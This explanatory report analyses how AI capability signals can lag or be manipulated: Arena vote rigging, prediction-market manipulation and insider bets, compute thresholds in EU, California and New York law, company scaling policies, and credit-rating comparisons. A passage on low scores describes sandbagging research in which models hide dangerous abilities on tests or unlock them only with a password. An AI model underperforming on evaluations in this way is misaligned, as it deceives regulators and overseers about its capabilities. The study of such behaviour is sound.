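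Attackers can improve a model's rank even by voting in contests where it doesn't appear. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all ratings together, so a vote against the rival just above their favourite also helps. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this to cast a useful vote in almost every contest. In its simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and one small model rose 15 places. Models in the middle of the table are close together, so such a rise is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could capture first place. *InterPol* (2026) simulates a narrower attack on about 140,000 contests, in which the attacker needs to recognise only the favourite and the three models that led at the start.

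Suppose the second-placed model on today's board is 7 points behind the leader, as it was on November 22, and has 10,000 votes. Seven points correspond to about one percentage point in its win rate, so an attacker would need to add about 200 wins to close the gap. As a rough estimate, that would take about 13,000 conversations if one in 65 gave the attacker a usable vote, as in the simulation. Arena collects roughly 15,000 votes a day in total, so the attacker would have to spread the conversations over weeks to avoid standing out.

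LMArena said in 2025 that Arena's defences included automated bot checks on every chat and vote, and a daily limit on votes from each IP address. It also delays the release of rankings so that staff can deal with problems by hand, which makes the ratings more trustworthy but less timely.

Statistical checks can catch an attacker who votes at random whenever the model they are promoting is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those contests, because those votes look like everyone else's. The paper suggests showing users a slightly falsified leaderboard so that anyone who copies it can be detected, but this makes the leaderboard less useful to honest readers.

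Some attackers would be very hard to stop. A developer can log everything its model writes and recognise the model's answers by looking them up. A rich attacker could hire ordinary people to vote. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but it would be least likely to notice the most careful attacks.

Bad votes can distort a ranking even when they aren't malicious. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

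### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues studied a case with no attacker. They searched existing records for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first, then recalculated the ratings without those votes to confirm the change.

| Contests | Votes in the data | Removals that change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
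| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

Two votes determined which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In those votes, one version lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Upsets like these move a rating almost twice as far as a loss to an equally rated model. Removing the two votes moved the losing version into first place, ahead of the other GPT-4 version.

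The result is less serious than it sounds, because an outsider can't delete votes. The top two models were also closely related and had almost the same rating, so it hardly mattered which came first. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also considered adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Their method needed five removals where Huang and colleagues had found two, so all these counts are upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed. Nine is far fewer than the 696 votes in the earlier simulation, partly because the data set is much smaller and because the method can choose which models meet, which a real attacker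 can't do.

In the same tests, moving a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the error ranges took 13 times as many changes, on average, as moving it ahead by any margin. It is therefore much harder to mislead a reader who treats models with overlapping error ranges as tied than to change the outcome of a prediction-market contract that pays out on a lead of any size.

### Moving a price

Anyone with enough money can move a market price for a while. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and sellers are offering 1,000 contracts at each price from 41 to 60 cents. Buying all 20,000 costs $10,100 and pushes the price to 60 cents. If the true chance is 40%, the contracts are worth $8,000, so the manipulator expects to lose $2,100. Keeping the price at 60 cents costs more, because the manipulator has to buy from everyone who notices that it is too high and sells.

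The cost of pushing up a market price depends on how many people are ready to sell. One AI contract in August 2026 had only about $23,000 in total trading, so a purchase of this size might have moved its price easily.

Experiments disagree on whether manipulated prices recover, but two found little lasting effect. In a laboratory market described by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, half the traders had a reason to push the price up. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders expected the manipulation and adjusted their offers. Rhode and Strumpf made large uninformed trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential campaign, and prices soon returned to near their previous level.

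In their 2025 paper *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices of 817 contracts on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still detect the effect after 60 days, although it had partly faded. Contracts with more traders, higher trading volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

The last study is probably the best guide to small AI contracts, because it covers many little-noticed questions rather than one famous election. Real money should attract more people to correct a mistake, but only if the possible profit is worth their time. Traders can check a contract on an arena rating against an outside source, but not one on an unreleased model.

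Trading volume is also unreliable. In wash trading, one person buys and sells between accounts they control, which makes a contract look popular without any change in ownership. This costs little where fees are low, and some traders do it hoping to earn rewards for activity. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues estimated in 2025 that wash trades made up about a quarter of all trading on Polymarket over roughly three years. The number of independent traders, or the cost of moving the price by ten cents, would better indicate how much to trust a price.

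### Trading on secrets

Insider trading makes a market's price more accurate but the market less fair. If an employee knows that a model will come out tomorrow and buys contracts on its release until the price reaches 90 cents, everyone watching the price learns that a release is likely. But the people who sold to the employee at 30 cents lose money because they didn't have that information.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer, alleging that the engineer used unpublished company data to bet on Google's list of top searches and made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (商傳媒, *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機*, 2026). The bets concerned celebrities (see also ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026), not AI models. In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot,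 *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Well-timed bets on GPT-5.2's release date also raised suspicion, as had earlier bets on GPT-5, but good timing alone doesn't prove that a trader had inside knowledge. Release dates are an obvious target for insider trading because many employees know them and they don't depend on how users vote.

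Insider trades could give a regulator an accidental early warning, but tolerating them creates three problems. Ordinary traders will leave a market in which they keep losing to insiders, and a market with few traders is easier to manipulate. An employee with a large bet may also try to delay a release or leak something misleading. And since observers can't easily tell an insider from an impostor, a manipulator can open a new account and place a large bet to make others think the trader has inside information.

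商傳媒 reports that Kalshi has started to require traders in some sensitive markets to disclose their jobs and has set up a way to report insiders. Disclosure may discourage employees from betting under their own names, but it does little to stop a friend from betting on their behalf.

### Betting on a rating and then voting

A bettor could also buy contracts on a model and then rig votes for it before settlement. Nobody appears to have documented a case, but the incentive exists because these contracts pay out on even a tiny lead, which a few hundred votes may be enough to reverse.

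If the contract on the model that is 7 points behind traded at 20 cents, a winning bet would make a profit of $4 for each dollar staked. With no effective defences, the attack costs a few hundred dollars, which the profit from a small bet would cover. If every conversation cost $2.20, the 13,000 conversations would cost about $29,000, and the bettor would have to stake more than $7,000 to make a profit even if success were certain. A bet of that size is hardly possible in a market with $23,000 of trading, but it is possible in Polymarket's main monthly contract, which had $4.2 million in October.

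Catching such a bettor would require both Arena's voting data and the exchanges' betting data, and no single organisation has both. Exchanges could make the attack less attractive by settling bets on an average over several weeks, or by splitting the payout when the leaders' error ranges overlap.

Learning a rating early is easier than rigging it. Under the May 2025 policy, a developer could ask LMArena for a model's score one day before publication, so its staff could know the score before traders did. The April 2026 policy no longer includes this option, but Arena still gives developers their private results for unreleased models, because private testing would be of no use to them otherwise.

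### When a low score is worth more

In all the manipulation described so far, developers want high scores. If scores above a threshold bring legal duties, a developer near that threshold may want to stay below it, and its rivals may want to push its score above it.

Lowering a score is much easier than raising one, which takes a better model or some way to cheat. A developer only has to give the model less time to think or fewer tools. On a test with a slope of 0.2, a model in the middle of the range scores about 5 percentage points lower for each point its ECI drops, so failing an extra 10 questions in every 100 across such tests would lower its index by about two points. That would have taken Claude Fable 5.1 from 166 to 164, below a threshold of 165.

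A developer can also use private testing to understate a model's capability. If it enters ten equally strong versions on Arena and releases the one with the lowest rating, it can expect a score about 15 points too low. It can also withdraw an unreleased model before the rating settles, or keep the model internal.

A more selective method is to hide one ability and leave the rest intact. In the 2024 paper *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues told models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on general tests. The researchers also trained models to hide such abilities unless the user gave a password. A developer could use the same technique to pass a safety test while keeping the full model available to its own staff.

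Outside testers can look for a model that does suspiciously badly on one kind of task compared with its general level. They can also insist on choosing the settings and on training the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. All of this takes more access than a public leaderboard has. Customers will discover that a model is overrated when they use it, but a developer has no reason to show them an ability it has hidden.

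## Which laws and company policies depend on these signals?

The European Union, California and New York all set thresholds in their frontier AI laws based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a threshold based on an Arena rating, a market price or a particular benchmark score. Benchmarks matter more in developers' own policies. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research.

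### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This definition moves with the frontier but is hard to apply, so the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

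The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that number, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before training ends. The provider of the invented model Heron would have had to notify the Commission by February 1 at the latest, when training ended, but the public index did not pass its threshold until June 14.

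The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider: the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses and number of registered users. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex doesn't mention arenas, but it doesn't stop the Commission from treating an Arena rating as an evaluation. The annex sets no deadline for a decision, and if a developer keeps a model internal, there are no outside users to count.

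The EU's code of practice also lets a company test a new model less thoroughly if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one already found safe. This gives the company another reason to want low scores. If the benchmarks are saturated, a more capable model may also meet this condition because the tests can no longer measure the difference.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or supplement it with benchmarks, without a new law. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best public models would gain 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six.

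### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. A covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, including models used only internally, which no leaderboard can list.

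The revenue test also lags. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 becomes a "large" developer on January 1, 2028, even if it passed that sum in the spring. A well-funded developer with no product might never qualify, however capable its models are.

From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A benchmark score would do badly on the first criterion because a model can't be scored before it is trained.

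New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. As amended, it uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must report annually. These reports give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the thresholds but do not change them automatically.

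### Why compute, and how it drifts

A developer can calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. The developer faces no access delay and almost no measurement delay, and the methods that can hide a model's ability on a test are difficult to apply to this calculation.

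But compute is an input, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in its policy. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, was built on V3. According to its technical report, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was therefore below the EU's compute threshold and far below California's, unless its additional training took twice as much compute as V3's.

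As training budgets grow, more models also exceed any fixed compute threshold, including many that are nowhere near the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, developers had trained more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The same threshold can still miss a capable model trained with less compute. Training compute also doesn't include the reasoning a model does when someone uses it, and the length of that reasoning can change what the model is able to do.

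### A threshold that moved by itself

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published an export rule that would have required developers to get a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen each time somebody released a stronger open model, without officials having to update it.

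The reasoning was that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months, which suggests that a closed model at the frontier in January would, on average, have become exempt from the control in about May.

That kind of threshold tracks whether models are available rather than whether they are safe. One open release anywhere in the world could have lifted the control on a dangerous group of models, and the threshold would have stopped moving if developers had stopped publishing weights. Officials would also have depended on benchmarks to decide which of two models was "less powerful". Nobody found out how well this would have worked, because the department announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

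| Rule | Trigger | Time from crossing to first duty | How the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks at most; can come before training ends | Commission acts; three to six months for objections |
| EU, designation | Annex XIII criteria | No deadline for the Commission's decision | As above |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP, used or planned | Covered from the start of training; report due by release | New law, after annual advice |
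| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California | New law |
| US export rule (withdrawn) | 10^26 FLOP and better than the best open model | Licence needed before any export | Moves with each stronger open model |

### What the companies test for

Companies' policies try to measure capability itself. They also influenced the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but that doesn't necessarily make every company threshold enforceable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document.

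The table compares the three companies' thresholds for AI research. All three also have thresholds for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability that triggers action | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could automate any team working on AI algorithms |
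| Frequency of testing | Risk report every three to six months, plus analysis of much more capable models | Major new models; no fixed interval | Regularly; more often if progress speeds up |
| Early-warning margin | No fixed number | The "High" level comes before "Critical" | An alert level below each threshold |
| Time from crossing to duty | 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model | Safeguards before release at "High", during development at "Critical" | Response plan, then a safety review before release |

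The same evidence could trigger one company's policy and not another's. If AI doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, but OpenAI would still be far from meeting its speed test, which requires five times the 2024 pace. In its framework, OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. Three months at that fivefold pace equals 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a company that waited for this evidence would get it very late. The framework's alternative test, a superhuman AI researcher, is meant to be the leading indicator.

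Google DeepMind's alert levels are the clearest example of a safety margin built into company policy. They are meant to flag a model when a later version might reach the actual capability threshold before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the threshold itself.

### The margin Anthropic gave up

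Anthropic's original policy also aimed to keep a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. It called for tests whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that one round of tests had run three days late and that rushed work produced poorer tests (Anthropic, 2026). It also dropped the buffer because it could not confidently predict one with its methods.

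By a rough calculation, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's example. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the buffer lasts less than five months. Testing every six months would then be too infrequent, because models could exceed the buffer before the next test.

The bigger change came on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic's policy was to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, which Semafor calls a binary trigger. The company replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because it saw no sense in stopping alone while competitors carried on. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also requires risk reports, each describing the models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A model that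 staff begin using the day after one report's cut-off could go seven months before a report covers it, unless Anthropic decides that it needs a separate analysis.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, "dramatic acceleration", has several conditions:

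- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further.

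Anthropic has revised this wording repeatedly. In April it clarified that AI progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. On July 8 it added that the threshold would not apply if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to its old rate, then AI accounts for half of all progress, yet under the new wording Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. This exclusion is defensible if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much the company depends on AI. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

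Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find another way around it. He argues that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when the rule is about to apply to the company.

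### How Anthropic measures its own pace

Anthropic judges the speed of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and can include models the company has not released. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used AECI scores to show how large a jump in capability Mythos Preview was.

A one-off jump in an index can look like a lasting acceleration when measured over a short period. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, one model adds an extra 6 points, and growth then returns to normal. Over the half-year that includes the jump, the index rises by 13.5 points, or 27 a year, almost double the old rate. Over two years it rises by 36 points, or 18 a year. Only the scores of later models can show whether the trend has steepened.

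Epoch AI handles this problem by fitting several shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line with one bend and various curves. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters, so Epoch AI compares the fits using a score that penalises complexity. With only a few recent models, even a careful comparison may not distinguish a jump from a bend.

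Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, described the company's models as of July 15. According to Mowshowitz, Opus models were on the old AECI trend line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic didn't think AI had caused the jump. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report also covered Model 2, an internal system the company did not plan to release. Model 2 was only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month's progress.

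CoBench, a more specific test, showed a larger improvement than the index. It consists of real problems from Anthropic's research that its staff have already solved, and a model has to find the cause of each. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A regulator who saw only the index would have missed most of this improvement in the ability that the threshold concerns.

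Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was still low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, says the company seemed less confident in this conclusion than before because the best task-based tests had become saturated.

### What METR found inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first public check on these judgments by an outsider with extensive internal data. METR had much more access than in an ordinary pre-release review. In September, for instance, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview, with ten business days to run a few tests itself. For the longer study, METR saw training data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. According to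 Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it did not try the unreleased models itself.

METR's central estimate, that the AECI is rising 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. An estimate published before METR added the latest internal models was about 1.7.

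The interval around METR's estimate reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are. The baseline is uncertain too, because Brinsa reports that a slow period before late 2025 may exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR's figure compares with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the index had grown by 15 points a year throughout that period, the measured rate of 29 would be almost double, but it would fall well short of the 36 needed if growth had once averaged 18 points a year over three consecutive generations.

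METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. Scripps News introduced *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) without that qualification, stating that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

METR's wider judgment also draws on evidence beyond the index, but readers can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing such details could make the danger worse. But the public has to trust METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which decides whether the threshold applies.

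### Why doubling is a late alarm

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two before AI progress doubles. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

In the policy's example, more compute and better methods each multiply effective compute by 3 a year, or by 9 together. Doubling that pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) a year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3, methods must contribute 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so they have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

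Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, or perhaps ten today, because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But METR gave those polls little weight, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

By the same arithmetic, AI that had tripled researchers' labour would have raised the overall pace by only 37%. A company could therefore change almost completely how it does research while its index stayed well below the threshold. METR had made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR asked for evidence that would give earlier notice than a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

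Anthropic describes the doubling as an early warning. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, defines the danger as growth in effective compute of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In the policy's example, normal growth is ninefold a year, so a thousandfold is only about 3.1 times the normal pace, since 9 to the power of 3.1 is roughly 1,000. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of three. If the AECI tracks effective compute closely, which nobody has publicly shown, the top of METR's plausible range almost reaches the bottom of the range Anthropic considers dangerous.

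### From "not yet" to "expected"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

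That criticism is fair. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would expect from "not yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

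In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published both its documents on November 5, and the next day Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

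The words "or expect" made that possible, because they let a company act on an expected doubling before enough new models exist to confirm it. But outsiders cannot easily tell when such an expectation became reasonable. The statement came 118 days after the August report's cut-off date.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists measures the company intends to have in place by then, including ambitious security projects, detailed logging of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The most definite new duty is to show at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version of the next risk report if that report covers a model above the threshold and has significant redactions. The report is due by mid-February 2027, about three months after the announcement. Anthropic must send it to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board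 and will ask the reviewer to comment publicly within another 30 days, so the review might not appear until late March.

Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has such a model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. That evidence would be hard to find, since GPT-6 Astra was level with Claude Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index in October. Anthropic would also have to know what unreleased models its rivals had.

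## What happened when financial rules were tied to slow ratings or fast prices?

Governments have used outside signals in financial rules for much longer than in AI rules. For decades, US regulators relied on credit ratings, which change slowly by design. Market prices were an alternative that changed faster, and economists have compared the two across thousands of companies.

### Ratings that change slowly on purpose

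A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The safest rating is Aaa on Moody's scale and AAA on the similar scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P). Each step on a scale is called a notch. A rating of at least Baa3 from Moody's or BBB– from S&P counts as "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". Agencies see confidential information from borrowers, so they ought to know more than most investors.

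Many investors still find ratings late. Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, cite a survey in which 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk, even changes likely to reverse within a year. Agencies deliberately ignore such temporary changes and respond only partly to lasting ones. They compared S&P's ratings with a statistical model of the same companies. S&P's ratings behaved most like those of an agency that waits until a borrower's long-term creditworthiness has moved 1.8 notches, then makes 70% of the adjustment for downgrades or 60% for upgrades. A company that deteriorates by 1.5 notches would keep its rating, and one that deteriorates by three would lose about two. The average delay is about half a year for downgrades and three-quarters of a year for upgrades.

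In January 2002, Moody's considered changing its ratings faster, but dropped the idea after investors, companies and financial authorities said they valued stability. One reason is that rules and contracts refer to ratings, which makes a rating change costly to reverse, as *Analyzing the Tradeoff between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* explains. If a fund has to sell a bond when it is downgraded and the agency restores the rating three months later, the fund has sold at a low price unnecessarily. Rules that depend on ratings therefore give the agency a reason to change them more slowly.

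Whether stability makes ratings less accurate is disputed. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* found that stable ratings predicted defaults worse and were prone to sudden large falls. But Kiff and Kisser (2018), in a later paper with the same main title, found no trade-off between stability and accuracy in the ratings banks produce for their own use.

### Swap spreads as an early warning

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The spread is the fee as a percentage of the insured debt, so at a spread of 2%, insuring $10 million of debt costs $200,000 a year. If a default would wipe out 60% of the debt's value, that fee would cover a yearly default risk of about 3.3% (2% divided by 0.6). Spreads also reflect other factors, such as how easy the contracts are to trade.

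*The price impact of rating announcements* (Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge, 2004) examined swaps on 694 companies and banks from 2001 to 2003. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in spreads around downgrades of BBB-rated borrowers, after subtracting general market movements.

| Downgrades | 60 to 21 trading days before | 20 to 2 days before | Day before to day after | 2 to 20 days after |
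|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 that followed another rating announcement | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 | Not significant |
| 114 that did not | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

When an agency had already issued a warning or an earlier downgrade, about three-quarters of the rise came before the new downgrade, compared with about two-fifths otherwise. Swap traders were therefore early, but partly because they had read the agencies' own warnings.

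Spreads still jumped when the downgrade arrived. The agencies may have known something traders didn't, or the jump may reflect forced selling. Many institutions are not allowed to hold junk debt, and Micu and colleagues note that these institutions often start selling well before a borrower's rating falls to junk. *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?* (Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai, 2012) found that a company's shares react less to a downgrade once swaps on its debt are trading, which suggests that swap prices reflect some of the news first.

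*Market-implied ratings and their divergence from credit ratings* (Hasan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from market prices, so it can include cases where spreads rose and no downgrade followed, which a study that looks back from downgrades would miss. It used Moody's own conversion of share, bond and swap prices into its rating scale for 1,898 US companies between 2002 and 2014. The gap between the market-implied and official ratings helped predict defaults six months ahead, and over three years it predicted them better than the official rating did. In early 2008, market prices implied a rating for the investment bank Lehman Brothers four to six notches below its official A1. Moody's still rated Lehman A2 early that September, days before its bankruptcy.

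Hasan and colleagues also warn that market sentiment makes these signals volatile and causes more false warnings. The share of warnings that are false depends on how large a gap triggers the alarm, but it is likely to be high because defaults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies will default within a year. An alarm that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 produces about 58 warnings, of which about 50 are false.

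Some false alarms may have helped prevent downgrades by prompting managers to respond to falling prices. Companies whose prices in all three markets implied a rating at least two notches below their official one, and that then avoided a downgrade over the following year, became more profitable than similar companies without such a signal. But the researchers had selected companies that escaped a downgrade, so part of the improvement would have appeared even if managers had ignored the market.

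Which signal is better also depends on how far ahead the user needs to predict. *Ratings Versus Spreads as Indicators of Price Risk* (Fridson, Yavuz and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 1958 study by Hickman of US bonds from 1912 to 1943. Agencies' ratings when a bond was issued predicted default over its whole life better than market prices did. Over a single year, prices seemed slightly better, though the evidence was thin.

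### Enron's last three months

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it collapsed in 2001. The spreads below come from Sender's 2001 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Some Early Warning Signs For Exiting Distressed Firms*. Most of the rating dates come from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), and the final downgrade comes from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*.

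| Date (2001) | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Enron's swap spread doubles to 2.75% |
| From October | The spread passes 5% after news of an official investigation, then reaches 15% |
| October 29 | Moody's cuts Enron to Baa2, two notches above junk |
| November 7 | A Moody's committee decides to cut Enron to junk |
| November 8 | Moody's reverses the decision before announcing it |
| November 9 | Moody's announces a cut to Baa3, the lowest investment grade |
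| November 28 | Moody's and S&P cut Enron to junk |
| December 2 | Enron files for bankruptcy |

Swap prices signalled Enron's trouble before its credit rating did. According to GlobalCapital's *Enron Widens As Investor Confidence Weakens*, the spread had reached 8% while Moody's still rated Enron three notches above junk. But the spread did not rise steadily. GlobalCapital's *Enron Tightens In Wake Of Utility Sale* reported that it fell from 3.15% to 2.75% when Enron agreed to sell a power company, because traders were gaining confidence in Enron's finances. Enron is famous because it failed, so its case doesn't show how often spreads rise at companies that survive.

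Moody's had good reason to hesitate, because its rating could bring Enron down. Some of Enron's contracts treated a junk rating as a default or required the company to hand over large amounts of cash as security. Enron was counting on a merger with a rival, Dynegy, and Moody's thought Enron could not keep an investment-grade rating without it. But the merger agreement let Dynegy withdraw if the rating fell. Either rating could therefore have seemed correct afterwards, because a junk rating would have ended the merger and probably the company, while an investment-grade rating gave the merger a chance.

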